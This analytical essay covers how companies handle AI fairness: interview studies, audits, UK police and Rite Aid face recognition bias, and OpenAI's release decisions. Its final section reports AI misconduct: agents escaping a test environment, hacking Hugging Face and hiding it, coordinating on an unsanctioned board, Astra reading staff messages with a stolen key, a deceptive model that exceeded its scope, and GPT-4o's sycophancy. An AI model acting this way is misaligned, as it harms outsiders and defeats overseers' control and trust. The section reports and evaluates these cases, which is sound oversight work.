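Companies also measured success in ways that left fairness out. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed most often said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue, and product teams tracked figures such as clicks and new users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that to get a feature slowed down for safety, his group had to show that leaving it alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. When ethics staff recommended software for comparing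 a model's results between groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

Much of the work fell to volunteers. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 11 did it outside their official jobs and 14 did it alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Volunteers can catch faults early, but whether they do depends on who happens to work at the company. A participant in the checklist study complained, "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something," so anyone who objected became a nuisance. Others feared for their careers. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and would have no protection.

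Frequent reorganisations made work harder for staff without formal authority, who rely on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups recommended a veto over AI systems, with no one able to overrule it.

### What managers say

Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva (a pseudonym), a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Launches already went through a review, he said, each team had its own standards, and a small team could not keep auditing every product. He called the company "well-managed" and said fairness problems rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

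Siva was right that a small team cannot check everything, but it could check the products most likely to do harm. His other argument is weaker, because a launch review that looks only at overall results will rarely reveal racial bias, however common the bias is.

The 15 product and program managers in the checklist study gave answers more like those of the ethics staff. One said that when time is short, teams first drop whatever is not part of the official process, even if everyone in the room cares about it. Another predicted that if the company established a process, its engineers would optimise for it. A third warned that a numerical target would be "easy to game".

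Holstein and colleagues first interviewed six product managers. When a manager could recall no fairness problems, the researchers asked about surprising system behaviour in general, which sometimes reminded the manager of a relevant case. Managers who report no fairness problems may therefore be sincere, even if they have encountered some.

### How far to trust these accounts

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the study mostly records one side of a disagreement. An executive who refused to delay a launch might have said that customers needed the product, or that the proposed fix would not have worked. One interviewee said product teams often feared that a fairness fix would make their models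 less accurate. He said that in his experience it did not, but nobody measured the models to check.

Holstein and colleagues recruited some interviewees from teams whose products had already attracted bad press, which would exaggerate how common known faults are. But they also suspect that the people who agreed to talk were unusually motivated to fix such faults. If so, less motivated teams probably did even less. The researchers distributed their survey through personal contacts and social media, so the respondents are not a random sample of the industry. Some questions also went to few people. For example, only about 70 respondents were eligible for the question on whether their team had any measure of fairness to track, and 23% of them said it did. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

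The close agreement among the four studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. All four recruited participants partly through contacts and referrals, so they may have reached overlapping groups of like-minded people. In addition, most of the people who wrote the first two studies worked for Microsoft.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. An engineer who blames the launch date for a missing test might have skipped it even with another month. To find out, researchers would have to watch teams at work, or change one condition and see what the engineers do. They have seldom done either. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Two thirds relied on interviews, while three observed people in their workplaces and two ran controlled experiments.

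Interviewees are more reliable about what they saw themselves than about what an absent executive was thinking, which they mostly have to guess. An engineer knows whether the team ran a subgroup test and whether anyone was assigned to run it, and has little reason to invent an embarrassing answer.

### What has changed

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a product for fairness, and those who had done so often improvised. In studies published after 2023, many participants described established procedures. Some teams now consider possible harm to minority groups while still deciding what a product should do. Some keep databases of faults that users report, and some employers count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

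Better evidence of change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A difference between samples cannot explain this shift, but the participants may also have learned what they were expected to say.

Practitioners have become more aware of AI harms, but Deng and colleagues report that they still often lack the training and company support to address them. In finance, hiring and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws apply, some companies made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many companies now formally assign responsible-AI work, but cites extensive research finding that leaders resist it and the pace of the industry discourages it.

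Monitoring after release is especially weak. After release, the product teams in the checklist study typically tracked revenue, speed and the number of users but not fairness, even when they had checked fairness beforehand. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used.

A team's claim that it had never thought about racial bias was plausible in 2018 but is much less convincing for a product released today, at least in the United States and Europe. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia, so they provide little evidence about the Chinese companies that make some of the leading face recognition products.

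### Checklists and internal audits

Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted a formal process, so that raising a concern would no longer mark someone as a troublemaker. The checklist they helped design covers six stages, from the first idea for a product to changes made after its release. It avoids yes-or-no questions and numerical targets. For one item, the team considers which groups the product could harm, in what way, and how the harm compares with the benefits.

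Some participants worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. Aviation had this problem in the 1980s, when misuse of checklists contributed to several airline crashes. Pilots missed critical steps because they skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) also warns that staff may misuse or ignore tools that do not fit their working routines and incentives.

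The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed is more thorough. It has five stages, each of which leaves a set of documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it may harm and which of the company's principles apply | The product team's requirements and ethical aims; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
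| Mapping | Find out who works on the product, interview them and begin listing ways it could fail | A map of the people involved, a diagram of the system and a report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of the data and the model, and note what is missing | A checklist of records, "datasheets" describing the data and "model cards" describing the model's intended uses and performance |
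| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and recommend what to do | An updated risk analysis, a repair plan, a history of the design and a summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two imaginary projects. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger, and tests show that the software works less well for some under-represented groups. The company could release the booth after adding photos of those groups and letting customers turn the automatic trigger on or off. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case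 could lead to a child's death, so the company might halt or cancel the project.

That decision comes in the reflection stage, after testing and before launch, when the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. The auditors advise but have no veto. The procedure addresses some of the complaints in the interviews because it starts early, assigns named people to look for harm and records what they find. But it does not change who sets the launch date, and its records could be used against the company in court.

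Both projects are imaginary, so they cannot show how often such an audit would change a real release. Raji and colleagues say audits are necessarily "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and consider it critical to slow down, though managers whose competitors release products every week may disagree.

### What auditors lack

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools, some inside technology companies and others at universities, charities, news organisations and government agencies. They also collected 390 tools, counting guides and checklists as well as software.

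More than 180 of the tools help auditors set standards, and about 75 of those are statements of principle or similar documents. Over 110 measure or explain how a system performs. Just over 40 help people discover harms, about a dozen give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and two help auditors communicate their results.

The shortage of tools for discovering harms matters because an auditor has to know what to measure. Software that compares error rates between racial groups would not have flagged the health algorithm that predicted cost, because its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. To find the bias, someone had to think of counting patients' illnesses. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that the people a system affects can often point to harms that experts miss, but few tools help auditors find and work with those people. Public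 databases of AI incidents are useful, but they mostly record harm that has already happened.

Access was one of the problems auditors mentioned most often. One auditor at a civil society group said companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Some companies make auditors explain their plans in advance, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. Others have raised the price of the interfaces researchers use to collect data.

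Auditors who collect data without permission take a legal risk. In the United States, many fear that breaking a website's terms of service could count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook suggested that it had to do this under a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. It backtracked after the agency called the claim inaccurate.

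One auditor, a journalist, argued that access inside a company can mislead auditors because the company controls what they see, and that a system's outputs are what affect people. The journalist would have preferred an exemption from the hacking law to the access that EU rules promise. The argument is reasonable for products that anyone can query, such as face analysis software, but the study of the health algorithm needed a hospital's records.

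Even auditors who get the data spend much of their time making sense of it. One who worked for a government said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools built to help with this.

The sample has two common weaknesses. The researchers, several of whom audit AI systems themselves, recruited first from their own professional contacts, and all the interviewees worked in North America or Europe. Auditors also have an interest in saying that they need more access. A company might answer that it must protect customers' privacy and its trade secrets, but the study gives that argument little space.

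Better tools would not guarantee that anyone acts on an audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 auditors and found that 80% had made recommendations that were not carried out (cited in Ali and colleagues). The 80% includes auditors whose advice was ignored only once, so it does not show what share of recommendations companies ignore. Some of the ignored advice may also have been poor.

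## Records of two face recognition deployments: UK police and Rite Aid

In September 2024 UK police chiefs received the results of an independent test for bias in their face recognition software. They made a change in response, then reversed it a month later. Ministers' statements, the test report and police documents obtained by journalists show what officials knew at each stage, which interviews seldom can. A US federal regulator made public the details of a second case, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition. Both the police and Rite Aid used software from outside companies, so in each case the buyer and the seller could have tested it before it was used.

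### Ten years of searches, 2013 to 2023

The Police National Database, which UK police forces use to share records, holds about 19 million custody photos of people they have detained. Officers can search those photos for an unknown suspect's face using software from the German company Cognitec. According to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the face search began in 2013 and was upgraded in 2021. Wilding (2026), a journalist whose employer belongs to the human rights group Liberty, writes in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that it launched in spring 2014.

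Alastair MacGregor, the first biometrics commissioner, might have asked for a test of the police face search, but he learned of its launch only afterwards. In January 2014 he heard that police were exploring plans for the search and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later, at a meeting of police chiefs, he learned that forces had already uploaded 12 million photos and switched the search on five days earlier. His successor, Paul Wiles, warned in 2017 that the uneven quality of custody photos could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations".

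In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law by using live face recognition, which scans passers-by. The court faulted the force for not checking whether its software was biased. The ruling concerned a different tool, but it made the question of bias hard for any UK force to overlook.

Searches of the national database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, then to 85,000 in 2022, after the software upgrade. Home Office tests that year found that the new software returned seven times as many correct matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and uneven performance between racial groups.

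The ministry commissioned independent testing only in winter 2023, alongside work to increase the number of searches significantly. It could have done so earlier, because the testers used photos that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for an evaluation of another company's software.

### What the independent test found

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes the test. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The gallery contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. In a further 3,914 searches it had no photo of the volunteer, so any match was a false positive.

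The table shows the results as the laboratory lowered the threshold. The false positive rate is the share, among searches for people who were not in the gallery, that returned at least one match.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
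| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the system matched no two strangers, so false positives did not differ between groups. As the threshold falls, strangers begin to match, sooner in some groups than in others. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives among Black people at that setting were for women.

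Newspapers and campaigners have mostly quoted the rates at the 0.80 threshold, where the false positive rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate, 0.04%, is as large as the rate itself. The gap of four to five percentage points is much more reliable. By the formula for comparing two groups, about 140 unrelated searches per group would probably have been enough to detect the difference between white and Black people. Police already had custody photos labelled by ethnicity, often several of the same person, so they could have run a rough version of this test without recruiting anyone.

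The laboratory does not name the threshold that police use, and officials refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds the true match, if there is one, in over 99% of searches, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. The Home Office also says that the test showed bias at the police setting, whereas the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives at 0.85. Police have probably been using 0.80 or lower, so the rates that newspapers quoted may be too low.

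Real searches differ from the test in other ways. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, which makes false matches more likely. It does not contain equal numbers of people from each group, so the gaps between groups would differ too. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, while police often have a blurred picture from a security camera.

Most false matches pair people from the same demographic group, so who comes under suspicion depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated the results if the people searched for had the same racial mix as people arrested, about 10% of whom are Black. With a threshold of 0.70, Black people would be 25% of those whom the software wrongly ranked first. Part of the excess over 10% comes from the test gallery, a third of which was Black. With no threshold, when the software always offers its best guess, the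 share would be 14%.

### Police raise the threshold and lower it again

The Home Office received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the findings in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, then ordered them to use a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

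Police forces complained after the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council's documents record the objection that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". In October the council went back to the old setting, the same month ministers first learned of the bias.

With the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches no longer returned the possible matches they would have returned before. The laboratory's results suggest a much smaller loss of correct matches, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the share of correct matches found by about seven percentage points. Many of the removed matches may have been wrong, in which case the forces lost little of value. Or real police pictures may be so much worse than the volunteers' photos that correct matches also get low scores, in which case the higher threshold hid many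 actual suspects. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

The forces could have estimated how many of the lost leads were correct by taking a few hundred searches that no longer returned matches and counting how many of the earlier matches had led to a confirmed identification. Wilding and Boffey's account of the documents gives the fall in leads but not how many of the lost leads were correct. Without that number, the police could not know how many more crimes they were solving by accepting the extra bias.

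A threshold of 0.85 might have been a compromise. In the test, it found 97.4% of true matches and kept the false positive rate for Black women to 1.2%. The highest setting, 0.90, also produced a racial disparity, finding the true match in 83% of searches for Black men and 90.5% of searches for white men. That could mean fewer arrests of guilty Black men, but also less help in identifying those who are missing or dead, which is another use of the tool.

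The police forces' decision resembles that of the company in the economic example, which skips a test because most of the harm falls on others. Police wanted leads, and people wrongly suggested as matches had no say in the threshold. But leads also help victims of crime, so a high threshold is not obviously best for the public.

### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office defends the tool on two grounds. One is that it finds the correct match over 99% of the time, but this figure covers only searches for people who are in the database. False positives can still be very common in searches for people who are not. At a threshold of 0.70, the software found 99.8% of true matches but also returned a wrong match in 71.6% of searches for Black women who were not in the database.

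The better argument is that no one acts on the software's suggested match alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both should look for other evidence. If these checks always worked, a false match would waste some police time but have no effect on the innocent person. The laboratory left human review out of its test, so its results can't show whether the checks work.

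On 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police, published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored photos. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

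These findings contradict the Home Office's claim that users "always" seek corroboration, though they do not show that review usually fails. Even occasional failures matter because police run so many searches. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If one in 1,000 of the searches with a possible match led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 215 wrongful arrests a year.

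*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes one such arrest in January 2026. Police held Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, after the software matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury, who has a beard, thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no facial hair. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. The force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology but that it saw no need to draw wider lessons from it.

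His photo was in the database because police had arrested him by mistake in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and had kept the photo after releasing him. One wrongful arrest can therefore make another more likely. A court ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photos of people they released without charge, and the 2026 inspection again found photos that forces should have deleted.

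In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested for stalking. He had been 32nd on the software's list of possible matches. An officer who goes that far down a list is choosing among many people who look somewhat like the suspect, nearly all of whom must be innocent.

According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. Even then, this was weak evidence that none had occurred, because people may never find out that software suggested them as a match. Choudhury, for example, found out only after he complained.

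### Disclosure, a late replacement and a new law

The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. Use of the tool kept growing in the meantime. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate, which later criticised the checks, urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing an investigation.

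The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) the day after the report was published. It had learned of the bias only the week before and called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Officials had by then known about the draft findings for about 20 months. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), writing for the local officials who oversee police forces, complained that nobody had told those officials or the affected communities either. They concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards" and that it was "more by luck than design" that no individual was known to have been harmed.

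When it published the results, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement, which police would start testing early in 2026. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary, in its letter *Facial recognition technology* (2026), whether forces were still using the old software outside the pilot. In November the Home Office said the new software would be available to forces "from next year". By then at least two and a half years will have passed since it saw the draft findings. Raising the threshold would have taken far less time, as the police showed in 2024.

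The Home Office announced the delay on 4 November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which also promised new legislation. The government plans to require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. A legal code will set standards for police, and a separate one will cover businesses such as shops.

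A duty to test would have helped in 2013 or 2021, but it would not by itself have changed the decision of October 2024, when the police had an independent test and still chose the more biased setting. To prevent such a decision, the code would need to limit which thresholds police may use, or the watchdog would need the power to limit them. After the policing minister wrote that the replacement "can be used" without statistically significant bias at some settings, the parliamentary committee asked whether police would have to use only those settings.

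The government's description of the new software also became more confident. In December 2025 a Home Office spokesperson said it had "no statistically significant bias", and by November 2026 the ministry was calling it "without bias". The second claim is stronger, because a small test can miss a real difference. In the test of the old software, for example, a threshold of 0.85 produced false positives in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white women, but with only 401 volunteers the laboratory could not rule out chance.

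### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The software compared camera images of customers with a gallery of suspects and alerted staff when it found a match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the company in December 2023. The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the software's accuracy before using it, failing to ask the suppliers whether they had tested it, and failing to measure false positives once the system was running.

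A shop needs this check more than a police force does, because nearly everyone its cameras record is innocent. Suppose 10,000 people visit a chain's shops in a day, five of them are in the gallery, and the software wrongly flags one visitor in 200. Staff would receive about 50 false alerts and at most five correct ones. A trial in one shop, with staff recording whether each alert was correct, could have revealed such a high share of false alerts within days.

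According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rite Aid staff confronted customers because of bad matches, told some to leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation attributes the harm partly to poor photos, poor training, and Rite Aid's decision to use the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations. The regulator found higher false positive rates in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

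The choice of shops would have compounded the effect of the higher error rates. If two thirds of the shops with cameras were in non-white areas, and the software made twice as many errors per shop there, those shops would produce 80% of the false alerts. A test of the software could reveal the difference in error rates, but testers would also need a list of the shops to find the combined effect.

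The FTC's order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The company had stopped using the system about three years before the ban, which did not help customers whom staff had already accused.

### How testing falls between vendor and buyer

A face recognition vendor can measure its algorithm's errors by race on its own photos, or have NIST measure them for free. But it cannot know how good a customer's pictures will be, who will be in the gallery or which threshold the customer will choose. The buyer controls all of those but may have no labelled photos and nobody qualified to run a test. Both may then rely on the vendor's good laboratory result instead of testing the system as people will actually use it.

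In the UK the responsibility was split further. Cognitec made the software, the Home Office bought it, the police chiefs' council set the threshold, and individual forces supplied the pictures and made the arrests. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. A Cognitec manager told the site that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias. If the vendor is right about its own product, a less biased version was available but not in use. The Home Office may have decided against the upgrade because it was already planning to switch suppliers, or it may not have known what the upgrade would do.

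Rite Aid is a simpler example of the same gap. The FTC alleges that the company neither tested the software nor asked its suppliers for test results, and the suppliers apparently sold it anyway. Economic models of disclosure suggest that a vendor has little reason to volunteer a bad result to a customer who doesn't ask.

A buyer can close much of the gap before release. It can require the vendor to report errors for each group at several thresholds, then run the software on its own pictures and gallery. It can also decide what difference between groups it will tolerate before anyone depends on the leads. The Home Office has done part of this for the replacement software, from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it before rollout, using the same volunteers' photos, and the Home Office says the results will inform the settings and operator training. Those photos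 are better than many that police submit, so a trial on real police pictures would also be useful.

### Which explanation fits each period

None of the evidence suggests that the bias was impossible to find before release. In the police tool's first years, it probably went unnoticed because nobody tested the tool by race, at least not thoroughly. Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions had similar bias, but not when anyone first measured it, so somebody may have known sooner. From 2022 until early 2024, officials knew that errors were uneven but had not measured them in detail.

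After that, the police used the tool despite its known fault. This is clearest from October 2024, because the police had a remedy in place and removed it. They believed human review would protect people, but the inspectors' findings two years later suggest that they trusted that review too much.

The FTC's account suggests that Rite Aid never looked for false matches. Customers' complaints may have alerted someone at the company during those eight years, which would make the later period closer to a case of a known fault. The settlement does not establish whether this happened.

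These two cases cannot show how common such harms are. Both involve face recognition, and they are public only because journalists obtained documents in one and a regulator investigated the other. They also cannot establish that racial bias in the software caused a particular arrest, since white people get false matches too and officers make mistakes. In Choudhury's case, the police could say only that bias may have caused the arrest.

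It is also uncertain whether a test would have changed what Rite Aid did. The UK police had far better measurements than most buyers get, and they changed the setting in response for only about a month.

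## Records of release decisions at AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Companies that make chatbots cannot blame a gap between vendor and buyer for harms found after release. OpenAI, for example, builds the models behind ChatGPT, tests them, decides when to release them and can watch how people use them. It has also published accounts of several of its decisions. In April 2025 it released an update and withdrew it within days. In August 2026 it held back a model called Astra, then released it with limits in September. At the end of that month it cancelled Astra's successor.

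### An update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

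OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The company trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Each of the update's changes had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of its main score, which had limited flattery.

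OpenAI checked the updated model in several ways before release. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour gave generally good results. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and did not mention sycophancy.

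The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, OpenAI had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The people who approved the launch gave more weight to the good figures than to a few testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

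The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault, because flattery can raise the approval that the trial measured. Suppose that users approve of 55% of the old version's answers and 58% of the flattering version's. By the formula for comparing two groups, a trial with about 4,300 ratings of each version would probably detect the difference, and OpenAI would count it in favour of the flattering version. A larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The trial was also not an independent check on the training, because the training had rewarded the model for the same thumbs-up ratings. The health software that predicted cost had a similar problem.

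The fault therefore falls between those that nobody looked for and those that people knew about. A small test could have found it, such as giving both versions a few hundred mistaken opinions and counting how often each agreed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

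Real use revealed the problem in about three days, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old version for everyone. Economists who defend early release would cite that speed in support of their view. But a user who had made an impulsive decision in the meantime could not undo it as easily as OpenAI reversed the update.

### Harm during a test

The GPT-4o update could harm the public only after OpenAI released it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did harm during a test. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, they escaped a supposedly secure test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done.

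METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

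Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also described models escaping from closed environments during internal testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project.

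The agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test, not through a released product. The usual case for testing before release assumes that a product can't hurt outsiders until its maker releases it. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents were more dangerous in the test than they would have been after release. Testers often switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them.

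A test for dangerous abilities can itself harm people outside the company running it, so the company may spend too little on isolating its test systems. Running more of these tests on poorly isolated systems would increase the danger.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the attack was foreseeable is close to the question of whether a competent check of the test environment would have revealed the weakness in advance.

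OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. After the break-in, it paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and a new model must now pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it widely. Release is still a reasonable marker of when harm from racial bias begins, because models under test are not usually used to select job applicants or suspects. A company that used an unreleased model to screen its own applicants would be an exception.

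### A delay and a limited release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had "critical" cyber abilities. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over such concerns.

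OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later, it began releasing the model in stages as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

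AI companies usually publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on the July break-in. Testers gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted other targets nearby that the models were supposed to leave alone. With its safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55% of runs, while Astra never did.

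OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, to see how Astra would have handled them. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read staff messages without asking.

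The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into a public software project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that the systems might be simulated, which they were, and the institute does not know how much this affected Astra's actions.

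OpenAI thus released a model that it knew would sometimes exceed its instructions. The UK police had also kept using face recognition with a known fault. Unlike the police, OpenAI disclosed its model's fault at release, restricted the abilities that worried it most, and added automatic monitoring that can stop a task. If the monitoring works well, releasing a model with a known fault could be reasonable. Astra's first users could help show whether the monitoring works well, because their tasks were real.

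### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

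OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra differed from its decision on the GPT-4o update in April 2025 mainly in that it had tests for the fault and let the results stop the launch. In the April 2025 review, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and the results could not directly block a release. It promised to change that after the update failed, and the Astra decision is consistent with the promise.

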